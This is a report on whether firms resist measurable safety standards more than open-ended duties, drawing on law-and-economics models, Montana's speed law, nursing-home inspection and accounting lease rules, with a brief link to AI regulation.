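# Does the measurability of a safety standard predict industry resistance to it?

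## The claim and what would count as a test of it

Safety regulation consists of binding commands that governments give companies to prevent harm, such as a cap on chimney emissions, a crash test for new cars, or a duty to keep a workplace free of hazards. Legal scholars divide these commands by form into rules and standards. A rule attaches a legal result to facts that the law names in advance, while a standard states a principle and leaves a judge, jury or official to apply it to the circumstances. In Korobkin's (2000) example from *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, a 65 mile-per-hour speed limit is a rule, and a law requiring drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. People outside law schools call both kinds safety standards, so this report uses "open-ended standard" for the second kind, a duty such as "reasonable care" whose content courts or officials settle case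 by case, usually after the firm has acted.

A common claim about regulation is that companies accept oversight with open-ended criteria and fight oversight that sets a number they can visibly fail to meet. If the claim is true, it matters to anyone drafting requirements for advanced AI, because the requirements that outsiders could most easily check would also be the hardest to enact. Testing it takes some care, since "a number" and "fight" can each mean several things.

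### What measurability means

Montana once had a speed law close to Korobkin's example. It set no numerical limit but required drivers to go no faster than was reasonable and proper under the conditions, given factors such as traffic, brakes and the width of the road. In March 1996 a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles along a dry and almost empty road, clocked him at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. At oral argument in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful there, and he could not name one. He also agreed that each of about 190 patrol officers applied the law by individual judgement. The court struck down that part of the law as too vague to give drivers fair notice.

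Measurability is the extent to which two competent outsiders, given the same data, would agree on whether a firm meets the standard. Two police officers who see a radar reading of 85 where the limit is 75 will agree that the driver broke the law, but they may not agree if the law only requires a "reasonable" speed. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver calls this quality transparency and suggests measuring it by putting hypothetical cases to a random sample of the people whom a rule addresses and recording how often their answers agree.

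Diver distinguished a rule's transparency from its congruence, which is how well the results of applying it match what the rulemaker wanted. His example is the retirement of airline pilots. People would almost always agree on how to apply a ban on flying after a pilot's sixtieth birthday, but the ban would ground safe pilots of 61 and let some unsafe pilots of 59 keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" fits the purpose better, at least on its face, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. A firm that opposes a numerical standard may therefore object to being measured, or it may think, perhaps rightly, that the number measures the wrong thing.

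The most measurable kind of standard is a pass/fail metric. It specifies a quantity, a method for measuring it and a limit that separates compliance from violation. Without the method, two inspectors can accept the same limit and still disagree about whether a firm complies.

Wording is a poor guide to measurability, though. Korobkin describes rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum, and a law can move along it as courts apply it. A speed limit that judges often excuse starts to work like a standard, and a duty to provide "habitable" flats becomes a rule once courts treat a lack of heating as an automatic breach. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) studied 31 broad Australian requirements for nursing homes, some as vague as a "homelike environment". An independent rater visited about 50 homes alongside the government's inspectors and scored them blind.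 The two sets of total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency. American inspectors, by contrast, worked from hundreds of precise federal regulations, plus state ones. When two teams visited the same 21 homes in Tennessee a day apart, the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations the first had cited.

These figures are not quite comparable. The Tennessee figure counts only overlap among violations, which is a harder test than agreement across all ratings. The Australian ratings were consistent within states, but there were serious doubts about consistency between states. Still, Braithwaite and Braithwaite's explanation is persuasive. Nobody can check a thousand regulations in one visit, so American inspectors picked which to cite. Australian teams could discuss all 31 of theirs, and 93 percent of Australian directors of nursing had taken a course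 on what the requirements meant. Measurability depends on the training and inspection that accompany a standard as well as on its text. Researchers have seldom measured it, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite knew of almost no other data on agreement between inspectors in any industry or country.

### Strictness, legal force and detection

Strictness is how much a firm must change or spend to comply, whatever form the standard takes. A speed limit of 120 miles per hour is measurable, but most drivers would barely have to change how they drive to comply. If the law instead required a "reasonable" speed, and a judge decided that meant 40 on a clear highway, most drivers would have to slow down a lot even though the law contains no number.

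Legal force is also separate from measurability. An advisory sign before a bend shows an exact speed but is not legally binding. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) classify international agreements by obligation, precision and delegation (the authority of third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply them). These can vary independently, and they treat stringency as a separate question. For example, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise but expressly non-binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, though most of its commitments were in general language.

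How much a standard constrains firms also depends on the chance that violators are caught. A speed limit of 65 on a road without police leaves drivers freer than a vague law with a patrol car at every junction. The chance of being caught seems to matter to firms too. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, a study of nursing homes, found that certainty of detection partly predicted compliance, but that neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment did. New numerical limits often come with new monitoring, and a firm may object to the monitoring more than to the limit.

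Discretion is the room a regulator, court or firm has to decide what the standard requires in a given case. Precision does not always reduce discretion, though one would expect it to, and *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that high precision may indicate a low level of delegated authority. The nursing-home inspectors had so many regulations to choose from that they could write up one problem as a minor fault, a repeat violation or several violations at once, depending on how hard they thought the home had been trying.

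### Where the number sits

A law can contain a number and still leave its central duty open. If vehicles above ten tonnes must be driven "with care", the number determines only which drivers the duty covers. A speed limit of 65 sets what drivers must achieve, and a provision that lets the state suspend a licence after three crashes in a year sets when the government may intervene. The original claim is mainly about numbers that set what a firm must achieve. A company might readily accept a coverage number, especially one that exempts it. In AI law the usual coverage number is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model, and those duties may be as open-ended as "reasonable care".

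Diver adds that regulators can also be precise in defining violations, setting the scale of penalties, specifying the conditions for a licence or writing internal guidance on which cases enforcement staff should pursue. A driver may know the posted limit but not that officers ignore speeds up to five miles an hour above it.

It also matters whether the number describes an action or a result. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes regulation of means, such as inspecting equipment at fixed intervals, from regulation of ends, such as keeping emissions below a certain level. Both can be highly measurable, but a firm can inspect a valve every month if it chooses to, while it may try hard to meet an emissions limit and still miss it. If firms resist standards because they fear visible failure, they should resist limits on results more than equally precise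 rules about actions.

Many laws mix the forms. A UK government paper comparing goals-based with rules-based regulation found that pure versions of either are rare and that systematic evidence on how the two perform is limited. One common mixture is a broad goal with a safe harbour, a condition that protects a firm from being found in violation if the firm meets it. Unlike missing a pass/fail metric, missing a safe-harbour number does not by itself prove a violation.

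### Resistance and its traces

Resistance means observable efforts to block, weaken, delay, overturn or evade a standard. Before adoption, industry can lobby and submit comment letters, the written responses that American agencies invite on draft rules. Later, it can request delays, sue, or game the standard by improving the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. A study that stops at the final vote misses much of this. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* cites an estimate that about half of reported lobbying spending is intended to influence how agencies implement a law.

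Comment letters are useful data because they are public and respond to a particular proposal. *Comments That Count* (2026) examined letters on corporate-governance rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, and found that public companies mostly wrote in favour of management's interests. Company letters received 70 percent more citations than letters from academics, according to a summary of the research on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (2025). When the agency cited a company's pro-management letter in connection with a pro-management change, that company's shares fell by about 0.7 percent relative to the market over three days. Investors apparently thought that the managers had gained at the shareholders' expense. "Industry resistance" may therefore reflect the wishes of the executives who would have to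 answer for a failed test, even where the company as a whole has little to lose.

Counting letters alone would be misleading. *Public Pressure* found that 100 organisations mobilised more than 80 percent of public comments, and that most of the 100 lobbied in the same public-interest coalitions. A large number of letters mainly shows that campaigners chose to focus on that policy. We can learn more from who wrote each letter, what change they requested and how the letter was funded.

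Public statements are even weaker evidence. A company that minds only the expense can easily call a numerical standard arbitrary and rigid, or a broad duty vague and unpredictable, depending on which is proposed. Stanko argued that Montana's law failed to tell him how fast he could drive. He was right, but he was also using the argument to get out of a conviction, so we can't tell from it whether he would have welcomed a posted limit of 75.

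### Four rival hypotheses

The exposure hypothesis, as this report calls it, is that firms resist a safety standard more when it is measurable, because a number makes failure public and hard to dispute.

The certainty hypothesis predicts the opposite, because firms have to plan and an open-ended duty leaves them guessing how a court will rule years later. Some evidence for it comes from people and businesses that are regulated. When Montana's legislature was reconsidering a speed limit, the head of the highway patrol said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* that most people wanted a clearer definition of how fast they could drive. American nursing homes led the complaints about vague standards in their industry after inspectors passed one home and failed another in similar circumstances.

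The cost hypothesis is that firms resist expense, so they would resist a numerical limit and a broad duty equally if the two were equally strict. The control hypothesis is that firms favour whichever form lets them make the decisions. They would favour a broad duty if their own engineers decide what it requires, but a numerical limit if the alternative is an inspector with wide powers.

An invented example separates the first three. A firm could face either a numerical standard that will cost $10 million to meet or a broad duty that will cost $4 million or $16 million with equal odds, depending on the court. Both cost $10 million on average, so a firm that cares only about average cost should fight them equally. A firm that values certainty should prefer the numerical standard, and one that fears exposure should prefer the duty. Predictions based on control also depend on who interprets the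 duty.

| Hypothesis | Equal cost, outside official interprets the duty | Equal cost, firm interprets the duty | Cheap number, expensive duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | More resistance to the number | More resistance to the number | More resistance to the number than its cost explains |
| Certainty | More resistance to the duty | More resistance to the duty, if a court may later disagree | More resistance to the duty |
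| Cost | No difference | No difference | More resistance to the duty |
| Control | More resistance to the duty | More resistance to the number | Depends on who interprets the duty |

The exposure and control explanations make the same prediction wherever firms interpret their own duties. A study limited to such cases could therefore seem to confirm the claim even if the firms cared only about who decides. Simple versions of the exposure and certainty explanations do not easily explain the nursing home cases. In Australia, the industry joined unions, consumer groups and governments in agreeing to very broad standards, while in the United States the industry campaigned to have broad standards tightened. Control might explain the difference, since Australian homes could respond to inspectors' findings before the ratings became final, but the two countries differ in too many other ways to be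 sure.

### Why a fair test is hard

The biggest obstacle to testing the claim is confounding. Measurable standards are often also stricter, so a firm that opposes a numerical limit may be objecting to the cost of meeting it rather than to its measurability. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, observe that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements. But "softer" covers various combinations of lower precision, weaker obligation and weaker delegation, so a firm that prefers a softer arrangement might not object to precision. General duties can also cost firms less than they appear to. The National Academies point out that firms may underestimate their liability because they do not expect an accident, and that bankruptcy limits what they would have to pay after one.

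Montana shows how hard it is to hold strictness fixed even in a simple case. After the court's ruling, the state returned to numeric limits, with a top speed of 75 mph on interstate highways (Deseret News, *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*). The new law was plainly stricter for people who had treated the old one as permission to drive as fast as they could. Whether it was stricter for Stanko is harder to tell, since two juries had convicted him for driving 85 under the old law. Drivers who complained about the change may have objected to having a numeric limit at all, or only to a limit of 75.

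Timing adds another bias. Korobkin notes that a rule requires work early, when lawmakers must decide where to draw the line, while a standard requires it later, when somebody must apply it. Diver adds that drawing an objective line sharpens conflicts over values, which a looser formula lets a legislature put off. We should therefore expect fights over numerical limits before adoption, and fights over open-ended duties in enforcement and in court. A researcher who counts only the early fights will find support for the claim whether or not it is true.

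The other main obstacle is case selection. Regulatory episodes become well known because there was a fight, so a collection of famous cases leaves out the numerical standards that industry accepted without one. Participants also choose which standards to contest, and *Policy Influence* raises the possibility that groups decide whether to mobilise public pressure partly by how likely they are to succeed. A company that stays silent may therefore be content, or it may expect to lose. It may also have won early, since a proposal that lobbyists kill before publication receives no comment letters.

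The best comparison would follow the same firms under a numerical standard and a broad duty of similar strictness, from the first draft of each rule through several years of enforcement. Governments rarely create these conditions. The closest natural substitute is a case where a regulator replaces a broad duty with a number most firms already roughly meet. Strictness then barely changes for those firms, so cost is a poor explanation if they still resist. Safe harbours also let researchers observe firms' choices, because firms can either meet the number and gain protection or remain under the general duty without it. Those choices depend partly on cost, so the informative cases are those where meeting the number costs about as much as meeting the duty.

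## What economic and legal theory predicts

Economists and legal scholars have built several formal models of the choice between rules and open-ended standards. Most compare the two by their effect on society as a whole, so readers often have to infer firms' preferences from the costs that firms bear in each model. Some models imply that firms would prefer rules and others that they would prefer standards, mainly because the models differ in their assumptions about enforcement and who acts first.

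### Who pays to find out what the law requires

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) attributes differences in cost between rules and standards to when the law's content is determined. With a rule, the government determines the appropriate level of care once, in advance. With a standard, each firm has to estimate that level before it acts, and an adjudicator has to determine it again when judging the firm's conduct. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write but less to follow and apply.

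Suppose that finding the safe storage temperature for a chemical takes a $500,000 study. If 200 firms store the chemical, the government can write a rule after paying for one study, while an open-ended duty could lead the firms to commission 200 studies costing $100 million in total. A trade association could reduce that cost by sharing one study among its members, but it could not guarantee that a court would accept the result. Kaplow was comparing total costs rather than firms' preferences, but his analysis implies that firms in an industry with many members should want the government to publish a temperature, which fits the certainty hypothesis.

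*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), a later encyclopedia entry, separates a law's precision from when it becomes precise. Firms that ask for certainty are asking for precision in advance. A court could decide after an accident that the chemical should have been kept below exactly 4.5 degrees. Inspectors could apply that number consistently from then on, but it wouldn't help the firm that had set its thermostat a year earlier.

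### The price of guessing

A small example shows how much that certainty can be worth. Suppose each unit of care costs a firm 1, and a rule requires 5 units. The firm complies and pays 5. Now suppose an open-ended standard replaces the rule. The firm does not know what a court will require. It expects 5 units on average, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a standard deviation of 1, so the answer will fall between 4 and 6 about two times in three. If the firm falls short, even slightly, it pays a penalty of 20. It therefore chooses its level of care, c, to minimise

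c + 20(1 − Φ(c − 5))

where Φ(c − 5) is the probability that c units turn out to be enough. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, trace this type of cost function to work by Craswell and Calfee in the 1980s.

The firm should keep adding care as long as another unit reduces the expected penalty by more than the unit costs. At 5 units, extra care reduces the expected penalty at a rate of about 8 per unit. The rate falls to 1, the cost of a unit, at about 7.0 units, so the firm stops there. It still has a 2 percent chance of falling short, which adds about 0.4 to its expected cost, for a total of about 7.5.

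So the firm prefers the rule, even though both forms require 5 units on average. It would still prefer the rule if it required up to about 7.4 units. A company that campaigns for a clear number may therefore be willing to accept a much stricter requirement to get one.

The example has two parameters, the average requirement and the spread around it. Ye calls these toughness and vagueness in *The economics of auditing standards*, a thesis at the University of British Columbia. Ye models a contract between an auditor and prospective investors, and asks how parties with different incentives would influence auditing standards under different liability regimes. A later version appeared as Ye and Simunic (2012), *The Economics of Setting Auditing Standards*. In the example above, raising toughness from 5 to 6 adds 1 to the firm's expected cost. Doubling vagueness, from a standard deviation of 1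 to 2, adds about 1.8, because the firm takes 8.3 units of care and still has a 5 percent chance of falling short.

In the example so far, the government punishes every violation. In practice, it is usually easier to prove that a firm broke a numerical limit than that it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the government punishes 90 percent of violations of the rule but only 10 percent of violations of the standard. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is then 18, so the firm still complies at a cost of 5. The expected penalty for falling short of the standard is only 2, and any extra care would cost more than it saved in penalties. The firm therefore takes no care, expects to pay 2 instead of 5, and prefers the standard.

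| Case | Cost under the rule | Care chosen under the standard | Expected cost under the standard | Firm prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every violation punished, penalty 20 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | Rule |
| Same, with twice the standard deviation | 5 | 8.3 | 9.3 | Rule |
| Same as the top row, with a penalty of 100 | 5 | 7.7 | 8.0 | Rule |
| Penalty 20, 90% of rule violations and 10% of standard violations punished | 5 | 0 | 2 | Standard |
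| Penalty 20, 10% of all violations punished | 2 (the firm breaks the rule) | 0 | 2 | Neither |

If regulators reliably enforce the rule, the firm switches to preferring the standard when the chance of punishment under the standard falls below 25 percent. At 25 percent, the expected penalty equals the 5 units it would cost to comply with the rule. Between 25 and about 35 percent, the firm would still take no care under the standard, but it would prefer the rule because the expected penalty would exceed 5 units.

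In the bottom row, regulators rarely enforce either form of the standard, so the firm has no reason to oppose the numerical one. In the row above, the firm opposes the number because it brings a high chance of punishment. To an outside observer, that opposition would seem to confirm the exposure hypothesis, although the firm has only compared expected costs. Public embarrassment would strengthen the effect, since lost customers or a lower share price would add to the penalty for a visible failure.

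By contrast, if enforcement is equally likely under vague and precise standards, a larger penalty makes a firm spend more on precautions, so the firm values certainty more. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* presents a model in which high penalties favour a principles-based approach because it leads to more efficient investment, although imperfect enforcement reduces that advantage. Firms could therefore easily dislike a standard that works well for investors.

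### When uncertainty hurts firms and when it helps them

The worked example treats a tiny shortfall and a huge one alike. Baker and Raskolnikov argue that real enforcement is often different, because regulators concentrate on the worst violators. They show that this "targeted enforcement" makes vague law more costly even for risk-neutral firms, which care only about average cost.

Suppose a firm takes 5 units of care, and the chance that the regulator acts against it rises by 10 percentage points for every unit it falls short. If the requirement turns out to be 4 or 6, with equal odds, the firm is one unit short half the time, and its chance of punishment is 5 percent. If the requirement could instead be 3 or 7, the average is still 5, but the firm is two units short half the time, and the chance doubles to 10 percent. The firm loses more when the requirement is unexpectedly high but gains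 nothing extra when it is unexpectedly low, because regulators don't reward firms for exceeding the standard by a wide margin. The firm can adjust its level of care, but it had already chosen the best level before the range widened, so a small adjustment barely helps. The effect is the same if fines rise with the size of the violation.

Without targeting or rising fines, more uncertainty about the requirement hurts a firm with a safety margin, like the one that chose 7.0 units, but may slightly help a firm that has taken no care. For example, with 10 percent enforcement, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 3 would give the careless firm about a 5 percent chance that the court requires nothing, and its expected cost would fall from 2 to 1.9.

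Baker and Raskolnikov also consider uncertainty about facts. In one example, a livestock farm's waste permit sets an exact limit on a chemical in the soil, but the regulator might mismeasure a sample or mix it up with one from another farm. Under targeted enforcement, such errors harm the farm in the same way that vague law does. A tax test based on whether a company transferred "substantially all" of its assets is vague, and one that specifies a percentage is precise, but both depend on valuing the assets, which experts can disagree about. In the US Clean Air Act, Congress strongly preferred numerical emission limits but allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to prescribe equipment or designs where measuring emissions was not feasible. Baker and Raskolnikov would extend this exception to cases where measurement is possible but error-prone.

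A firm may oppose a numerical limit because it wants more certainty about whether it will pass, which complicates the claim that firms resist numbers because they fear visible failure. A noisy test creates this uncertainty, and a secret test model, like those in bank stress tests, can too. If the test is noisy, the firm might accept the same limit with a better instrument.

Other kinds of uncertainty make no difference in the model. A firm that is equally likely to face an inspection rate of 20 or 40 percent has the same expected cost as one that faces a known rate of 30 percent. The same is true of uncertainty about the size of the fine. Only the averages matter, and they matter a great deal, as the worked example showed. Actual people may behave differently. In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler draw on experiments to argue that people are deterred more when the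 size or probability of a penalty is uncertain than when both are known and the expected value is the same. If managers react this way, uncertainty could bother them even when it makes no difference to a risk-neutral company.

The result reverses when firms seek approval in advance. Firms can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission for a letter stating that its staff would not recommend action against a plan, or ask the tax authorities for a ruling on a transaction. For some activities, such as building something that breaks zoning rules, they must get permission. Baker and Raskolnikov assume that officials are cautious and tend to approve only plans that comfortably exceed the requirement. Suppose a firm proposes 5 units of care, and its chance of approval is 10 percent for each unit above what the official thinks necessary. If the official is equally likely to require 4 or 6 units, the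 firm's overall chance is 5 percent. If the official is equally likely to require 3 or 7, it is 10 percent. The firm gains from the wider range because its chance of approval is higher at 3 than at 4, while it is refused at both 6 and 7.

However, this result is about making a vague standard vaguer. A published number that guaranteed approval to anyone who met it could be better for the firm than either version of the standard, because it would leave the official no room to be cautious. The assumption that officials are cautious also rests largely on conversations with practising lawyers and former officials. It is plausible, since an official who approves a bad project will probably get more blame than one who turns down a good one, but it may not hold in every agency.

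Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton as evidence that companies dislike vague law. The survey was reported in 2015, when governments were negotiating major changes to the taxation of multinational companies. Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning, and three quarters said yes. Nobody had to pay the higher taxes, so the answers are better evidence that businesses want clarity than of how much they would pay for it. Baker and Raskolnikov acknowledge other possible explanations, such as managers imposing their own dislike of risk on the company. Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* adds that companies frequently complain about vague laws such as the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the US law against bribing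 foreign officials, though such complaints can be self-interested, as Stanko's was in Montana.

### Why large firms may want an open-ended standard

Kaplow's analysis assumed that everyone knows how much compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies what happens when only the firms know. In its main illustration, a regulator must set one capital requirement, high or low, for all banks. (Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses.) In one numerical version, high capital is worth 0.5 to the public and costs a low-cost bank 0.1 but a high-cost bank 1. The regulator would prefer the high requirement if most banks have low costs, but does not know how many do.

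Under a rule, the regulator must set the capital requirement from its best guess. Under a standard, it tells banks to take due care, sees how much capital they choose to hold, and then announces what was required. A bank that has to raise its capital pays an adjustment cost of 0.05 on top of the cost of the capital itself, and a bank that holds more than required can pay 0.05 to cut back. If every possible share of low-cost banks is equally likely, the best rule is the low requirement. Under the standard, low-cost banks start with high capital and high-cost banks with low capital, so the regulator learns the true share and imposes the high requirement when more than 55 percent of banks have low costs. Society gains 0.076 on average, compared with zero under the rule.

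Kotowski and colleagues compare the two forms by social welfare, but the banks' preferences can also be inferred from their numbers. No bank pays anything under the low-requirement rule, while under the standard a low-cost bank expects to pay about 0.08 and a high-cost bank about 0.21. Both types would therefore oppose the standard, even though it is better for society.

The banks would instead prefer the standard if the regulator's best guess would have led to a rule with the high requirement. A low-cost bank would pay 0.1 for certain under that rule, but under the standard it would sometimes pay only the 0.05 needed to cut back. A high-cost bank would pay 1 for certain under the rule, but under the standard it would pay 1.05 no more than half the time. So these banks would rank a lax rule first, the standard second and a strict rule last.

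Banks may also disagree about what the standard will require. In this model, a bank with high costs suspects that other banks have high costs too, and so expects a lenient requirement. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* develops the similar idea that people judge what a standard requires partly from their own characteristics. Uncertainty worsens incentives for people with moderate compliance costs and improves them for people with more extreme ones. Members of an industry association may therefore have quite different expectations of a vague standard, even when the association takes a single position on it.

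A small bank takes the eventual requirement as given, because its own behaviour hardly affects what the regulator sees. A very large bank can influence the requirement. Suppose there is only one bank, and high capital is worth 0.75 to the public. A low-cost bank can hold high capital from the start for 0.1, but switching to it later costs an extra 0.7. If the bank starts with low capital, forcing it to change would cost 0.8 even if it is a low-cost bank, which is more than the public would gain. A regulator that weighs costs against benefits will therefore leave the bank alone. The bank anticipates this, so it chooses low capital and pays nothing. If the regulator had thought low costs were reasonably likely, it could have issued a strict rule at the start, and a low-cost bank would have complied for 0.1.

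Theory predicts that large firms will favour open-ended standards more than small firms do, especially where changing course later is expensive. This fits the control hypothesis, but here the large firm gets the outcome it wants even though an outside official formally makes the decision. If there are a few large firms, each still has some influence, but less than a single large firm would.

Two assumptions make the advantage look bigger than it probably is. The regulator in the model cannot fine a bank for starting too low, and a large enough fine would make the strategy unprofitable. Firms in the model also cannot influence rules, because the regulator fixes them before any firm acts. Real companies lobby and file comment letters on draft rules, and the research on corporate-governance rules showed that this sometimes works. A large firm may be able to shape both forms, in which case its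 preference depends on whether it is better at persuading regulators beforehand or at getting them to accept what it has already done.

### Investing before the requirements are known

Firms often have to commit money before a regulator decides how strictly to treat them. Montagnes and Wolton (2017), in *Rule versus Discretion*, modelled a firm that must pay a one-off cost to enter a new market before anyone knows how much harm its product will do. The government can fix the level of regulation in advance (a rule) or let an agency choose it once the harm is known (discretion). Discretion differs a little from an open-ended standard, because the agency sets requirements for the future and does not punish past conduct. Under both discretion and an open-ended standard, however, the firm commits itself before it knows what it will have to do.

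In the model, whether the firm prefers a rule or agency discretion depends on whether it is unsure how much regulation it will face or unsure whether it will face any. In one of Montagnes and Wolton's numerical examples, the harm is equally likely to be moderate or severe. On a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 1 (the harm is completely removed), the government's best rule is about 0.73. An agency with discretion would choose 0.22 if the harm proved moderate and 0.84 if it proved severe, an average of 0.53. The agency's response flattens as the harm grows, because regulation that is already strict leaves little harm to remove and becomes increasingly expensive to tighten. The firm prefers discretion because it expects roughly a third more profit under it.

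Now suppose that the harm may turn out to be almost nothing. The agency would choose 0 if it does and about 0.62 otherwise, for an average of 0.31. The best rule is about 0.27, and the firm expects about 9 percent more profit under it. The difference arises because the government would ideally encourage production of a nearly harmless product, but regulation cannot go below zero. A government setting a rule in advance allows for this by compromising on a lenient level. An agency that responds to the facts as they emerge has no reason to be lenient about serious harm just because the product might have been harmless.

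When enough firms can enter the market, they can expect more profit under the rule than under discretion, even if they are sure of facing some regulation. However, the government can often do better than with a rule by giving discretion to an official who is sympathetic to business, since this encourages investment while leaving room to respond to serious harm. But a firm will invest only if it believes the official will keep the job, and once it has invested, the government has a reason to appoint somebody stricter. Firms may therefore object to discretion mainly because they don't know who will exercise it in five years.

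Montagnes and Wolton illustrate the argument with fracking in the United States. Texas and North Dakota guaranteed that they would add nothing to federal requirements, and fracking boomed there. Ohio and Pennsylvania chose to monitor air and water quality before deciding whether to add requirements, and growth was moderate. They suggest only that the form of regulation was probably one of many factors. Even that is hard to establish from this comparison, because a promise of no additional regulation is lax as well as certain, so it would attract drillers who cared only about cost.

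### Limits that keep competitors out

In all these models, regulation is a burden that firms would like to reduce. Buchanan and Tullock made a different argument in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) to explain why governments so often control pollution by direct limits when most economists recommend taxing it. According to Yohe's comment of the same title, they argued that the regulated firms prefer direct limits and have the means to press politicians for them.

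An output quota works much like a cartel. Suppose steel costs $100 a tonne to make and sells for $100, and the government wants to reduce pollution by cutting output by a fifth. If the smaller supply raises the price to $120, a quota lets existing firms keep the extra $20 on every tonne they still sell. A tax of $20 a tonne would lead to the same output and price, but the government would collect the $20. The quota benefits firms only if new competitors cannot enter and bring the price back down, so the argument is strongest where a limit on existing producers also restricts entry.

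Main and Baird (1976), in another comment titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, argued that the paper wrongly analyzed a case in which two people consume the same amount of a good but respond differently to its price. Their objection concerns which of the two would prefer equal quotas to a tax, and does not affect the steel example. Yohe questioned the paper's starting point, noting that later work on regulation under uncertainty had weakened economists' general case for taxes over limits.

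Buchanan and Tullock predict that firms will often prefer a quota to a tax on output or emissions, because the quota protects their profits. If firms mainly feared visible failure, they should prefer the tax. Both policies require measurement, but a firm that exceeds a quota has visibly broken the law, while a firm that pollutes more under a tax just pays more. Buchanan and Tullock did not compare rules with open-ended standards, but by their logic, an established company might support a demanding numerical safety standard that it already meets and a new competitor would struggle to meet.

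### What decides the direction

In theory, therefore, measurability can either increase or reduce resistance. Firms have reason to fight a number if it makes punishment much more likely. If punishment is about as likely under a number as under a vague standard, the worked example suggests they should prefer the number. Larger penalties strengthen that preference as long as regulators enforce the vague duty often enough for firms to take it seriously. Small firms gain more from having the government work out the requirement for them, while a large firm's own conduct can sometimes determine what a standard comes to mean. Firms that can seek advance approval from a cautious regulator may want a vague standard to be made vaguer, but they would not necessarily prefer the vaguer standard to a number that guarantees approval.

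Strictness can outweigh all of these factors, since a firm will usually prefer a lax numerical standard to a strict broad duty, and vice versa. With strictness held fixed, the models suggest that resistance to numbers is likely to come from large firms that regulators have rarely punished under an existing broad duty and that would find it expensive to change their practices. Requests for a number are likely to come from small firms that face frequent inspections and heavy fines and have nobody to ask beforehand whether they comply.

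## Experiments, surveys and shorter comparisons from other industries

Researchers have compared precise and imprecise standards most directly in accounting, where two sets of standards long treated the same transactions differently. American companies follow US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), which often sets numerical cut-offs. Companies in much of the rest of the world follow International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which more often state a principle and leave the company and its auditor to apply it. Accountants call US GAAP rules-based and IFRS principles-based, although SEC staff pointed out in a 2003 study for Congress that each contains both kinds of standard.

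### How managers behave around a bright line

Leases are the most common test case. Until 2019, an American company had to record a lease as a debt if it ran for at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, if the payments were worth at least 90 percent of the asset's value, or if it met either of two other tests. Under IFRS, a company had to record the debt if the lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership. If a machine had a useful life of ten years, an American company that leased it for seven and a half years had to show a debt, but one that leased it for seven years and five months could often keep the lease off its balance sheet and look less indebted. Accountants call a cut-off like this a bright line.

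Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments on how chief financial officers apply the two kinds of standard. (Schantl and Wagenhofer's model of accounting penalties, described in the previous section, has the same main title.) According to *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), a review by the consultancy Brattle, nearly 100 American executives decided how to report hypothetical leases. They were less likely to report aggressively under the less precise standard. Under the more precise standard, a strong audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) restrained them somewhat. Brattle suggests that executives may be more careful under a vague standard because they fear litigation.

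The officers also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard, although precision might be expected to produce agreement. A numerical threshold may give managers two defensible answers, one based on the arithmetic and one on the economics, and they may differ over which to choose. But measurability depends on agreement among outsiders, and two auditors checking the 75 percent test would probably still reach the same result.

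Real companies seem to behave like the executives in the experiments. Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, examined leases from 2007 to 2009 in a matched sample of Fortune Global 500 companies, some reporting under US GAAP and some under IFRS. Companies under the two systems also differ in their home countries, courts and auditors, so matching cannot rule out every other explanation, but the experiments' similar results support the finding.

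However, *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* found this effect among managers with short-term incentives and the opposite among those with long-term incentives. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet and varied both the standard and the type of auditor. A principles-based standard restrained the managers only when the auditor also cared about principles. Who checks compliance therefore matters as well as the text of the standard, as it did in the Australian nursing homes.

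Auditors have described the same behaviour. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one large accounting firm to describe clients who they believed had tried to manage their earnings, meaning to steer reported profit towards a desired figure. The auditors recalled 515 attempts and had required adjustments in 44 percent of them. Where a standard was precise, managers tended to structure a transaction to fall on the favourable side of the threshold. Where it was imprecise, they tended to leave the transaction unchanged and rely on a favourable judgement. Auditors were less likely to require an adjustment when managers matched their method to the standard in this way, perhaps because they had chosen the method that was hardest to challenge under each standard.

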